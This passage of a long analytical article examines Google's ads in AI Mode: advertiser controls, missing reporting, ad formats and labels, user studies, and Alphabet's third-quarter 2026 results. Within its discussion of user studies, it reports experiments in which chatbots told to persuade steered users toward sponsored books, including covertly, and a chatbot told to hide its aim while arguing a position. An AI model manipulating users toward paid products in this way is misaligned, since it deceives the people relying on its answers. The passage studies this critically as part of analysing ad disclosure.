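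Until this autumn, advertisers could keep their ads out of AI Mode by using only exact and phrase match. When Marvin called the September change small, Higman objected that the rules had changed. Previously, Higman said, ads could appear there only through AI Max, Performance Max, or broad match with Smart Bidding, Google's automated bidding. Marvin replied that Google had limited the change to searches with "explicit and direct user intent".

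Google has a reasonable case, because someone who types "pool vacuum cleaners" into AI Mode probably wants much the same thing as someone who types it into ordinary search, and the advertiser has already agreed to pay for that search. But a click from AI Mode may not be worth the same amount, because the user has just read an answer that may recommend particular products and might click the ad only to compare prices. An advertiser that suspects this can't act on it without giving up the ordinary searches too.

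The shop can still avoid exploratory questions by leaving AI Max off and using only exact and phrase match, but it would also lose the broader matches in ordinary search. If it does use AI Max, it can write instructions in a feature called AI Brief, such as to favour certain audiences or never mention prices. Google introduced AI Brief in English, and Schwartz (2026) reported in September, in *Google Ads New AI Max Reporting For Search Ads Journey*, that its audience targeting worked in seven more languages. These instructions can influence who sees the ads and how they are worded, but Marvin's examples didn't include a way to exclude AI Mode.

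Before the rollout, advertisers also worried about weaker results and brand safety, the risk that an ad appears beside something embarrassing, according to EMARKETER's *Google looks for wide release of ads in AI Mode*. Digiday's *Pitch deck* reported that Google's first sales presentation for AI Max, an 11-page document, left marketers with "more concerns than clarity". Google then tried to address those concerns in a 26-page version.

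### Was the click worth its price?

Google's reports group AI Mode ads with other ads at the top of the page, Marvin confirmed in Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. The company is still considering what separate reporting should look like. Without figures for individual turns, Vyrloom can't tell whether people clicked its ad after one question or four.

On the AI Overviews help page, Google gave two reasons for not providing a breakdown. Ads in Overviews were still at an early stage, and its reports focus on what advertisers will find "most actionable". The second reason is weak because advertisers could already act on a breakdown. A shop that found its AI Mode clicks were worthless could turn off AI Max or lower its bids. A breakdown would be more useful still if Google let advertisers opt out.

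*Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns* (Rijo, 2026) describes new columns that give more detail about AI Max. They show whether the advertiser or Google's automation was responsible for the match, landing page, headline and description. The columns don't identify ads shown in AI Mode, though. AI Max ads also appear on ordinary results pages, and Shopping and broad match campaigns can get ads into AI Mode without AI Max.

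Advertisers may not be able to recognise AI Mode searches by their length. Google says these searches are three times as long as traditional ones on average, but *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) analysed more than 400 accounts and found no clear shift towards longer queries. The reports may leave out or shorten what people typed, or AI Mode may still account for too few of the searches in them. If one reported search in twenty came from AI Mode and was three times as long as the rest, the average length would rise by only 10%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary changes.

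Even with complete reports, an advertiser would learn very little from a follow-up like "anything cheaper?" Search Engine Journal points out that conversational searches are less structured than keyword searches, so advertisers may find it harder to understand which prompts led to their ads.

In a second invented example, the pool shop buys 100 clicks at $5 each and earns $60 before advertising on each vacuum it sells. Seventy of the clicks come from ordinary search and lead to nine sales, for a profit of $190. The other 30 come from AI Mode and lead to one sale, for a loss of $90. The shop would do better without AI Mode, but the campaign looks worthwhile because its account shows only the total profit of $100. It is just as possible that AI Mode clicks are worth more than the rest and the shop is bidding too little for them.

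Google's answer to this is Smart Bidding, which sets bids automatically according to the advertiser's goals. If the software detects that AI Mode clicks rarely lead to sales, it should bid less for them, and the shop wouldn't need to see the breakdown. This may well work, but the shop can't check, and it would be relying on the company it pays for every click.

The shop could run its own test by turning off AI Max or broad match in some regions and comparing sales there with sales in the other regions. This would measure how much the broader matching adds to sales, but it would also remove ads from ordinary searches, so the shop still wouldn't know how much of the difference came from AI Mode.

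## How the ads are worded, placed and labelled

Advertisers don't fully control the wording of their ads in AI Mode. Google chooses among the lines they supply, sometimes adds its own text, and in the newest formats has Gemini write much of the ad. Google puts some ads below the answer and others inside it, where the word "Sponsored" may be the only thing that distinguishes them from ordinary recommendations.

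| Ad type | Where it appears | Who writes the text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ads | Below the answer | The advertiser, though Google picks and combines the lines | One "Sponsored" above the group |
| Product cards and carousels | Inside or below the answer | The retailer, through its product data | "Sponsored" |
| Text links (September test) | In a passage that looks like part of the answer | Apparently Google's AI | "Sponsored" above the passage |
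| Conversational Discovery ads | In AI Mode, exact position unclear | Gemini, alongside the advertiser's material | "Sponsored" |
| Highlighted Answers | In a list of recommendations | The advertiser, plus Gemini | "Sponsored" on the item |
| Direct Offers | Within the answer | The advertiser sets the terms, and Gemini can put the deal together | Not specified in Google's May announcement |

### From below the answer to inside it

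The text ads below an answer are the most similar to ordinary search ads. The advertiser supplies several headlines and descriptions, and Google chooses which to combine. HubSpot's headline in Patel's screenshot joins "AI Search Visibility Tool", "Try it Free for 28 Days" and "See Results in Minutes" with dashes, so Google probably assembled it from three supplied lines. HubSpot may have written every word of the ad without seeing that combination. According to Froggatt, Google built a new headline for almost every conversation in Adthena's August data.

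Product cards need even less writing, because a standard Shopping ad takes its text, price and picture straight from the retailer's product data (PPC Land, 2026).

Brodie Clark reported that ads could at first appear only at the end of the answer. On 25 May 2026, he posted a screenshot of sponsored items mixed with unpaid ones and called the change "the biggest step Google has made so far at monetising AI Mode". Search Engine Roundtable (2026) published the screenshot along with one from Patel, which showed cards with only a shop's name, logo and price. It was unclear from the report whether the mixing was new, because Google already did the same in ordinary search, a practice it confirmed in October 2023 and calls dynamic ad placement. The shopping carousels that Clark found inside answers at the end of August went further by putting a whole row of ads between paragraphs.

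The September test went furthest in making ads look like the answer. Patel's screenshots, which Schwartz published, show the word "Sponsored" above a passage of prose with ordinary-looking text links. Schwartz tried a similar query and got normal ads, clearly separated below the response. Schwartz thought the new ads looked too much like unpaid text, but doubted they would get as many clicks as the usual format, because people tend not to click links in AI answers. If that's right, the ads that are hardest to recognise may also earn Google the least, which would be a good reason to drop them.

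### The formats from May

Google presented two new ad formats for AI Mode on 20 May, both in testing in the United States. In one, called Conversational Discovery ads, Gemini writes the ad to fit the user's question. Google's example is someone who wants their home to smell like a spa or a rainy forest without much maintenance. Gemini would pick out the features of a product, such as a diffuser, that suit that request. Someone who asked about covering up dog smell might see quite different text for the same diffuser.

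A Highlighted Answer is an ad that appears as an entry in a list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. Google says the ad must be highly relevant and high quality. PPC Land points out that only the "Sponsored" label distinguishes the ad's position from that of the unpaid entries. Google does not say in its announcement whether the ad is an extra entry or replaces one that AI Mode would otherwise have recommended, so a user who asks for the five best apps could get four plus an ad.

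The sponsored coffeemaker that Juozas Kaziukenas found in May was a Highlighted Answer, according to MediaPost. Kaziukenas argued that an ad in the middle of an answer influences how people read the rest of it. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, noticed that the copy under the ad seemed AI-generated and found the "blending of organic and sponsored" troubling. Reed Donaldson, who works in business development at the marketing firm QuinStreet, said Google moves irrelevant ads down, and he saw no reason a brand shouldn't be able to pay to show a product that meets a need.

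Donaldson's argument works better for a block of ads than for a list of recommendations. People looking at a block know that every company in it paid. In a list headed "best language apps", they reasonably expect every entry to have been chosen in the same way, but even a relevant ad is there because a company paid for it.

Google also expanded Direct Offers, a pilot from January in which brands such as Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal show deals to people shopping in AI Mode. Advertisers can upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons, and limit how Google uses them. Gemini then builds a deal to fit the search, such as a bundle of products. Google said the offers would now appear within the AI Mode response, and that travel companies including Booking and Expedia would soon be able to show them to people planning trips.

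### AI explainers

Both new AI Mode formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a short text that Gemini writes after evaluating information about the product. Google displays it next to the advertiser's own material. The July version of Google's help page on ads in AI Overviews didn't mention explainers, but Google's documentation did by early November. Rijo reports that advertisers can't write, edit or approve the explainers, or opt out of them.

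In Patel's screenshot of four ads, a sentence between the word "Sponsored" and the first ad suggests that, to get started with AI SEO, the reader "can explore services that offer audits, visibility tools, or help with content optimization". No advertiser wrote this sentence, and it reads like the rest of the answer, as advice from the assistant. But it appears under the ad label and introduces four companies that have paid to be there.

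Neither Patel nor Schwartz identified the sentence as an AI explainer, and Google hasn't confirmed this. It differs from the explainers Google described in May, which evaluate a particular product. Still, it fits the ads closely, because the four companies offer audits, visibility tools and help with optimising content. Google's software probably wrote the sentence after the ads were chosen, although these are also the obvious things for an AI SEO company to sell.

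Google uses "independent" to mean that the advertiser has no say in the text. This protects users from one kind of bias, since HubSpot can't instruct Gemini to call its tool the best. But Google wrote the text and gets paid when someone clicks the ad, so it has a financial interest in the ad's success. In the same announcement, Google described a similar explainer for shopping ads in ordinary search as "highlighting why your product may be the right choice", which sounds more like a sales pitch than a review.

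A user who mentions having a tiny kitchen and asks for an espresso machine might see an ad for a very wide one. A reviewer would point out the width. If Google's explainers also mention such drawbacks, they could make the ads more useful than anything the advertiser would have written. Someone could check by collecting a few hundred explainers and counting how many mention a drawback.

### Labels in AI Mode and in ordinary search

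In October 2025, Google redesigned the ad labels on ordinary results pages. A single large "Sponsored results" label now covers each group of text ads and stays at the top of the screen as the user scrolls through them. A "Hide sponsored results" button collapses the group. Shopping ads have a similar label, "Sponsored products".

In Patel's screenshot of AI Mode, one "Sponsored" label covers all four text ads. A still image can't show whether the label stays in view during scrolling. If it doesn't, someone on a phone could easily see the third or fourth ad with no label on the screen.

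AI Mode does not seem to have the hide button. Engadget noted in November 2025 that there seemed to be no way to hide its ads, and Rijo's detailed description of the four-ad block a year later doesn't mention one either. Each card does have a three-dot menu. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* describes an ad menu that lets users see who paid for an ad, see why Google showed it to them, and report it. The menu in AI Mode probably offers the same options, but users have to open it separately for each ad.

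*Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of ads that software tools feed to AI agents, lists five elements of good disclosure: a sponsored label, the advertiser's identity, an explanation of why the ad was selected, the commercial relationship, and separation from unpaid results. None of the ads in the study had all five. Patel's block would do fairly well, because the label, names and separation are visible and the menu could supply the rest. A Highlighted Answer would fail on separation even if it were clearly labelled.

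Mixed carousels are harder to label. In late October, Patel found AI Mode product results under a line that could read "Sponsored" and "All products". In *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, Schwartz (2026) was unsure, even with the screenshots, whether the items under "All products" were ads. Schwartz has published more than 39,000 articles on the site, so an ordinary shopper is unlikely to be better at telling which items are ads.

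A Google spokesperson told Schwartz that the layout was an experiment and that "all sponsored listings are labeled". If so, any listing without the label is unpaid. But shoppers can use this only if they know it, and "All products" sounds as though it could include ads.

Google has a separate set of labels for ads made with AI. *AI Transparency in ads* lists a menu item, "How this ad was made", for ads with AI-created or AI-edited material. *Publishers face Google AI ad labels in California, South Korea and Vietnam* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google was automatically labelling ads made with its own AI tools in those three places. *Google AI Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a new version of the label in December, which reads "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI". It's unclear whether an AI explainer would trigger this label, since Google adds the AI text to the ad. A Conversational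 Discovery ad would seem to need both an ad label and an AI label, because an advertiser paid for it and Gemini wrote it.

### Do people notice the ads?

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had 179 people use it for everyday tasks. One group got no ads, a second got unlabelled ads, and a third got ads with a disclosure. The chatbot guessed each person's interests from the conversation, picked a suitable product and worked it into the answer. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a suggestion to track calories with a particular app. The participants didn't know the experiment was about advertising, according to AIhub's *you probably wouldnt notice if an ai chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

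In the group with the disclosure, 49.15% noticed no ads. That percentage matches 29 people out of 59, so the true rate could plausibly be from just over a third to more than 60%. Very few people clicked the disclosure, and some asked the chatbot about its ads instead.

The study's ad format is a poor model of Google's block of text ads. The researchers put the ad in the middle of a sentence and the disclosure in the bottom right corner of the screen, while Google puts a label directly above a group of cards with logos. People would surely notice more of Google's ads than of the researchers' ads. The September text links are a closer match because they are also part of the prose, though they have a label immediately above them.

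*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger pair of experiments, in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

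| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

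Position alone made very little difference, but telling the model to sell had a large effect. It then wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one and attached more caveats to the unsponsored books. The caveats were the best predictor of which conversations ended with a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't vary them experimentally.

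The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence against labels, because the researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of about ten points, and the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a cut of about twelve. They also ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

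For the accuracy figures, the researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and gave anyone who answered no a score of zero. Someone could have seen every "Sponsored" label, considered the advertising open, and answered no, so the 35.1% doesn't mean that almost two-thirds of people missed the labels.

The chatbot with neutral descriptions is the closest comparison to AI Mode. It showed its books in a swipeable carousel with the sponsored ones first. If Gemini writes the answer without regard to who has paid, Google's ads should have a similarly modest effect. SE Ranking found that advertisers had no advantage in being cited, which is some evidence that it does. The explainers are a greater concern, because in them Gemini writes about a product that somebody is paying to promote. Nothing suggests that Google tells Gemini to disparage the alternatives,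 as the models in the experiment did.

### Where a labelled ad should go

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the position of an ad. The researchers took 258 conversations, each with an AI answer and a matching ad, and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. They made 18,576 judgments, half with the ad labelled as sponsored and half without a label.

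They turned the overall preferences into a score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people didn't care where the ad went.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer but a labelled ad after it. When the ads were labelled, the scores imply that about 59% of people with a preference between those two positions chose the ad after the answer. A label makes an ad within the answer an interruption, because the ad can no longer pass for part of the text.

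This supports Google's original layout, with labelled ads below the answer, over the newer layouts that put ads inside it. The labelled ad after the answer also got the highest score when people had to choose which ad they would rather click. They were choosing between two positions, so the result can't predict how many people would click in practice, and Google has real click data that may show the opposite.

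Ai and colleagues note that their ads were part of the answer, not a separate block. The typical ad took up 25 words of a 194-word response. Four cards with logos are much more conspicuous, and nobody in the study saw more than one ad in an answer.

### Trust in the answer

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that labels its ads clearly therefore risks losing users' trust, at least when the ads are part of the answer.

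Salvi and colleagues found something similar. Participants chose whether to keep their book or take a dollar, and could change their minds after being told which books had been sponsored. The share keeping the book then fell by 1.2 points in the search condition, which could have been chance. It fell by 3.2 points for the chatbot with neutral descriptions and by about 5 for the chatbots that tried to persuade, including the one with labels. People seem to hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a search page, but the changes were small, and most participants who had chosen to keep their book still kept it.

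Survey results are less favourable. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable and two people (4.2%) considered them acceptable. Respondents' most common worry was trust and objectivity. The sample is tiny, and people often object to advertising in principle but keep using services that have it.

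The wording of a disclosure may also matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in Britain with a chatbot that argued for a position on a public issue. Some participants saw only an "AI-generated" label, while others also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide its aim. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The study wasn't about ads, and companies are unlikely to display such instructions with theirs. But a "Sponsored" label shows only that somebody paid, not how the payment affected the text.

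### Labelling rules and Google's defence

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. In 2013 its staff advised search engine companies that ad labels should be unambiguous, large enough for people to notice and close to the results they cover. European Union consumer law requires companies that show search results to disclose clearly which are paid ads and which rank higher because someone paid. Google hasn't announced AI Mode ads for any EU country, so this rule will apply to them only if it does.

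Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, created a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated material. That disclosure wouldn't replace an ad label.

Patel's block appears to follow the American advice, with a plain one-word label directly above the ads. The sentence below the label is more debatable, because a reader could still take it for the assistant's own recommendation. The "All products" carousel follows the advice least well, since even a specialist couldn't tell from the heading which items were ads.

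Google defends the ads by saying that it labels every one. Sood reported that it promised clear labels when it announced the ads in ten more countries, and Google calls its standards for the prominence of ad labels "industry-leading". It also argues that the explainers make ads more transparent because they give people information that the advertiser didn't write. To support the new formats, it cites a survey in which 75% of people reported faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. The survey can't show whether people recognise the ads, because Google commissioned it from Ipsos in December 2025, months before announcing the formats, and everyone in it already used Google's AI answers for shopping.

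Google's best evidence that people are comfortable with the ads is Thakur's statement that they click sponsored and unpaid entries in product lists at similar rates. This could mean that people see the labels and don't mind, or that they don't notice the labels.

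## Why Google wants more ads in AI Mode

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, the same day that Thakur announced ads in ten more countries. Revenue from Google Search and related services rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about half of Alphabet's total revenue. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the number of searches had grown at its fastest yearly rate in five years.

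Revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter (Search Engine Journal) to 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google was getting many more searches but earning less from each one than the growth in searches would suggest, and it said AI Mode was part of the reason.

### What Google told investors

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode searches currently earn less than ordinary ones and that this had slowed revenue growth. He also mentioned currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Google did not say how much less AI Mode earns.

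Some coverage left out the other two reasons. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reproduces a Register article in which Schindler attributes the slowdown to "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", as if that were the whole explanation. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) more carefully calls it a contributing factor.

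In the first quarter, Schindler credited a "strong FX tailwind", meaning that Google's revenue from abroad was worth more in dollars. Part of the 19% growth therefore came from exchange rates, and growth was likely to slow somewhat once they stopped helping.

On Alphabet's third-quarter call, management said it was extending ads to more AI Overviews and AI Mode queries, to more countries, and to follow-up questions in the United States. This account comes from 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a summary and AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call.

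Schindler also gave two reasons to expect AI Mode to pay off. Many of its queries are "upper funnel", a marketing term for queries from people who haven't yet decided what to buy. Most are also "incremental", meaning they add to the searches people already make on Google rather than replace them.

### What a thousand searches earn

A simple formula shows where AI Mode could be falling short:

Revenue per 1,000 searches = 1,000 × ad coverage × ad load × clicks per ad × cost per click

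AI Mode can earn less than ordinary search even if the price of a click and clicks per ad (the share of ad appearances that lead to a click) are the same in both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people click 5% of ads and each click costs $2. If 20% of ordinary searches show ads, with three ads each, a thousand searches show 600 ads, which get 30 clicks and earn $60. If only 10% of AI Mode searches show ads, with two ads each, a thousand searches show 200 ads, which get ten clicks and earn $20, a third as much.

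The next table applies those rates to a small search engine over two years. In both versions of the second year, people make 15% more searches and use AI Mode much more.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, AI Mode only adds searches | Year 2, AI Mode also replaces some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 950,000 | 950,000 | 900,000 |
| AI Mode searches | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Revenue | $58,000 | $61,000 | $59,000 |
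| Revenue growth | | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Revenue per 1,000 searches | $58.00 | $53.04 | $51.30 |

Revenue grows far more slowly than searches in both versions, but only the last column shows a real loss. In the middle column, every AI Mode search is extra, so the company is $3,000 better off than the year before even though the average search earns less.

This makes Schindler's two statements slightly hard to reconcile. If every AI Mode query were incremental, low earnings from those queries could explain why revenue grew more slowly than searches, but AI Mode would still be adding to revenue. It can reduce revenue only if it replaces searches that would have earned more.

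Google could lose money even if "the majority" of AI Mode searches are incremental rather than replacements for ordinary searches. In the example, Google earns $20 per thousand AI Mode searches and loses $60 for every thousand ordinary searches they replace, so it comes out ahead only if fewer than a third are replacements. If 40% are replacements, Google earns $20 and gives up $24 for every thousand AI Mode searches.

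Google was already making the claim about incremental queries in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), when search revenue growth was still speeding up.

Query counts are also hard to interpret. Gadget Hacks points out that Google's earnings remarks don't include the absolute number of searches, and that what counts as a query may have changed along with the product. If Google counts every follow-up as a query, someone who asks AI Mode about a phone, then a cheaper phone, then a case has made three. In ordinary search, the same person might have typed one query and opened several pages. Some of the record growth in queries could then come from people using more queries for the same shopping, and revenue per query would fall even if revenue per shopper didn't.

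### Why four ads don't earn twice as much as two

Going from two ads to four doubles the ad load in the formula, but it would double revenue only if the new ads got as many clicks as the old ones, at the same price, without taking clicks from them.

In the earlier example, 100 of the thousand AI Mode searches show ads. Suppose each of those 100 shows two ads, and the upper ads get six clicks in total and the lower ones four, earning Google $20. Google then adds a third and a fourth ad to each search, which get two clicks and one click in total. One of those three clicks comes from a person who would otherwise have clicked a higher ad, so total clicks rise from ten to twelve, while the share of ads clicked falls from 5% to 3%. The extra places go to advertisers who pay less, as C and D did in the pool vacuum auction, so the average price per click falls from $2 to $1.90. Revenue rises 14%,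 to $22.80.

If Google instead showed two ads on 200 of the thousand searches, revenue would double to $40, provided the additional searches were as valuable as the first hundred. They probably wouldn't be, because Google presumably puts ads on the most promising searches first. Even so, showing ads on more searches looks like a much better way to raise revenue than adding a fourth ad to searches that already have some.

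That is also what Google said it would do. Ads in more countries and on more queries raise coverage, and so do ads under follow-up questions if each follow-up counts as a search.

### The slowdown was in clicks

Revenue grew 12%, roughly the combined effect of an 8% rise in paid clicks and a 4% rise in cost per click. The figures fit together because Alphabet, according to Rijo, defines cost per click as click-driven revenue divided by the number of paid clicks.

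Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half. Cost per click rose 4% over the nine months, at roughly the same rate throughout. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore came from slower growth in clicks.

If searches grew by more than 8%, which seems likely for a five-year high, people clicked fewer ads per search than a year earlier. Lower ad coverage in AI Mode could explain the drop. So could people clicking less after reading a full answer, or advertisers in some industries cutting their budgets and leaving Google with fewer ads to show.

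Exchange rates are a weaker explanation. They change how many dollars Google gets for a click in Germany, but not how many Germans click. If they had been the main problem, growth in cost per click should have slowed, but it didn't. Either the effect was small, or prices in local currencies rose fast enough to hide it.

Alphabet's click figures include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play as well as in search results, so some of the change may have nothing to do with search. The company does not publish a separate figure for AI Mode.

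### How much could AI Mode explain?

Part of the slowdown may come from comparison with strong quarters a year earlier. Search revenue growth rose steadily through 2025, Search Engine Journal reported, so each quarter of 2026 had a harder comparison than the last. Before the results, investment columnist Daniel Sparks suggested looking at growth over two years instead, and wrote that a fall from 31% would be an early warning that AI was hurting search.

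| Quarter | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Second | 12% | 17% | 31% |
| Third | 14.5% | 12% | 28% |

The two-year rate fell by less than the headline rate. If it had stayed at 31%, third-quarter growth would have been about 14%. By this rough measure, the harder comparison accounts for about half of the drop from 17% to 12%. The other half, roughly $1.4 billion of revenue, may reflect AI Mode, currency and advertisers' spending.

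AI Mode could have caused a shortfall of that size, but probably not under the assumptions in the example. Similarweb put AI Mode at 6.8% of searches in October. If each of those searches replaced an average ordinary search and earned nothing, Google's search revenue would be about 7% lower than without AI Mode. If only 40% of them were replacements, the loss would be nearly 3% if AI Mode earned nothing, and about half a percent if it earned a third as much per search as ordinary search.

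The effect on yearly growth would be smaller in each case, because AI Mode already existed a year earlier. AI Mode could therefore account for most of the remaining slowdown only if it earned very little, replaced more searches than Schindler's "majority" suggests, or replaced unusually valuable ones. The numbers fit better if AI Mode is one of several causes.

By the same arithmetic, growth of only about 10% in the next results would keep the two-year rate at 28%, because search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, described the third quarter as the second slowdown in a row. A third slowdown would not by itself mean that AI Mode had become a bigger problem.

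### The share fall and the fourth ad

On 29 October, the day after the results, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was their worst day since the company listed in 2004 and wiped out $482 billion of market value. Such a large fall over weak search revenue gave Google an obvious motive to show more ads, and Patel's screenshot of four ads came out six days later.

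But investors had other things to dislike. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected about $3.01. It spent $51.4 billion on data centres and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and said this spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. It also lost $8.66 billion on its holdings in other companies, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

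These factors are not equally important. The investment loss comes to about 70 cents a share before tax, which is most of the earnings shortfall, but it is a poor measure of how Google's business is doing. Operating profit rose 30%, and Google Cloud did better than analysts expected. Alphabet had already reported negative free cash flow in July, and it left its spending forecast for 2026 unchanged. The slowdown in search and the explanation for it were among the few new pieces of bad news about the core business, so they probably contributed a good deal to the 12.6% fall, though nobody can say with any confidence how much each factor contributed.

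Alphabet also needs the money. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that capital spending was 121% of cash from operations, and reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. But more ads in AI Mode would do little to close this gap soon. Search revenue would have had to be about 14% higher, with no extra costs or tax, to cover the $9.1 billion shortfall on its own. Some of the shortfall was also temporary, because it included a $5.2 billion European fine and payments for chips that Alphabet will deliver to customers later.

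Google already wanted more ads in AI Mode before its bad quarter was public, so the drop in its share price can't have caused most of what observers saw that autumn. Google began testing ads in AI Mode in May 2025. It described its plans for making money from AI Mode on an earnings call in February 2026, when search revenue growth was still accelerating. Rows of four product ads were appearing by the end of August, and Google announced the ten new countries the day before the shares fell.

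It could still have caused the fourth text ad, since Google could probably apply ordinary search's four-ad limit to AI Mode in less than a week. But the timing is weak evidence of a link, because Google runs experiments all the time and a screenshot taken in any week would have come soon after some event.

This kind of reasoning can easily go wrong. In another screenshot from the same week, posted on 30 October by a user named Len Raleigh, the AI Mode button was missing from the search bar in one Chrome session. Raleigh called it "just a test" and still had AI Mode on other machines. Schwartz could not reproduce it, but at least one headline linked the missing button to the fall in Alphabet's shares. The same bad results could therefore be used to explain both Google's supposed retreat from AI Mode and its decision, a few days later, to put more ads there.

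### Will the gap close?

Pichai compared the present situation to the move to mobile phones more than a decade ago, when Google first worked on making search good for users and then on making money from it. The comparison is reasonable. In the early 2010s, a click on a phone typically earned Google less than a click on a computer, and investors worried about this for years even as search revenue kept growing.

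A simpler reason to expect some of the gap to close is that Google restricted ads in AI Mode during the third quarter and has since begun to relax several of the limits. Google showed ads there only in the United States, so AI Mode would have earned less per search worldwide than ordinary search even if an American AI Mode search earned as much as an ordinary American one. Google also kept out most exact and phrase match keywords and nearly all healthcare advertisers.

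In April 2025, about a year after AI Overviews launched in the United States, Schindler told investors that they were earning at about the same rate as ordinary search. This suggests that AI answers don't necessarily put people off clicking ads. But it isn't an example of Google closing a gap like the one in AI Mode, because Overviews were added to ordinary results pages, which already made money and have room for the usual ads above and below the answer. AI Mode removed that page, so Google has had to build up the advertising again.

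Others doubt that the slowdown will pass. Duane Forrester (2026) argues in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that all but one of the reasons Google gave for it are temporary. The exception is presumably AI Mode, since exchange rates and advertisers' budgets tend to go up and down.

*GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*, by the research firm Forrester, makes the more general argument: "Answers don't pay. Decisions do." A shop will pay more for a click from someone who has typed the name of a particular vacuum, and may be about to buy it, than for one from someone who wants to know why the pool is green. If people mainly ask AI Mode the second kind of question, its searches will earn less even with ads on all of them. Schindler's description of the queries as "upper funnel" supports this, although he meant it as good news.

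Research covered by UCLA Anderson Review gives the argument some support, but also makes it less worrying for Google. People who started using AI chatbots took their questions there instead of to Google. They still saw about as many search ads as before, because the ads had mostly appeared on navigational searches, in which someone is looking for a particular site, and apparently seldom on questions.

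If the same is true of the questions people now ask in AI Mode, their revenue should be compared with what similar questions earn in ordinary search, not with the average search. For example, a thousand questions about green pools might earn $5 in ordinary search and $4 in AI Mode, while a thousand average searches earn $60. AI Mode would earn far less than the average, but Google would lose only $1 per thousand questions that moved there. The danger for Google is that people also start using AI Mode for searches that earn more, such as choosing a laptop or a hotel. Pichai said commercial queries were growing too, but did not say how many of them were in AI Mode.

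Google's average cost per click rose 4%, as before, so prices offer the pessimists limited support. Many cheap exploratory clicks from AI Mode should have slowed that rise, though AI Mode may be too small to affect the average yet. The figures so far point to a shortage of clicks. Google can address that by showing ads on more searches, but it has less control over how much a click is worth to an advertiser.

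The earnings gap between AI Mode and ordinary searches will very likely narrow as ads reach more countries, but some of it will probably remain because people ask AI Mode more questions before they buy anything. The United States is the best place to measure how much remains, since Google has been running the ads there longest. If AI Mode searches there still earn far less than ordinary searches on the same subjects once both show ads equally often, the cause is how people behave in a conversation, and showing more ads won't close the gap.

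## What more ads do to users over time

Google starts earning from a fourth ad as soon as people click it, but the possible harms take longer to appear. If the extra ads are poor, people may learn to skip the whole sponsored block, including ads they would once have clicked. They may also ask AI Mode fewer questions or use a competitor instead. A two-week test would measure most of the new clicks but very little of these changes in behavior.

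Several companies have run experiments long enough to measure such losses. None tested AI Mode, but one series ran on Google's ordinary search pages.

### How Google measured ads blindness

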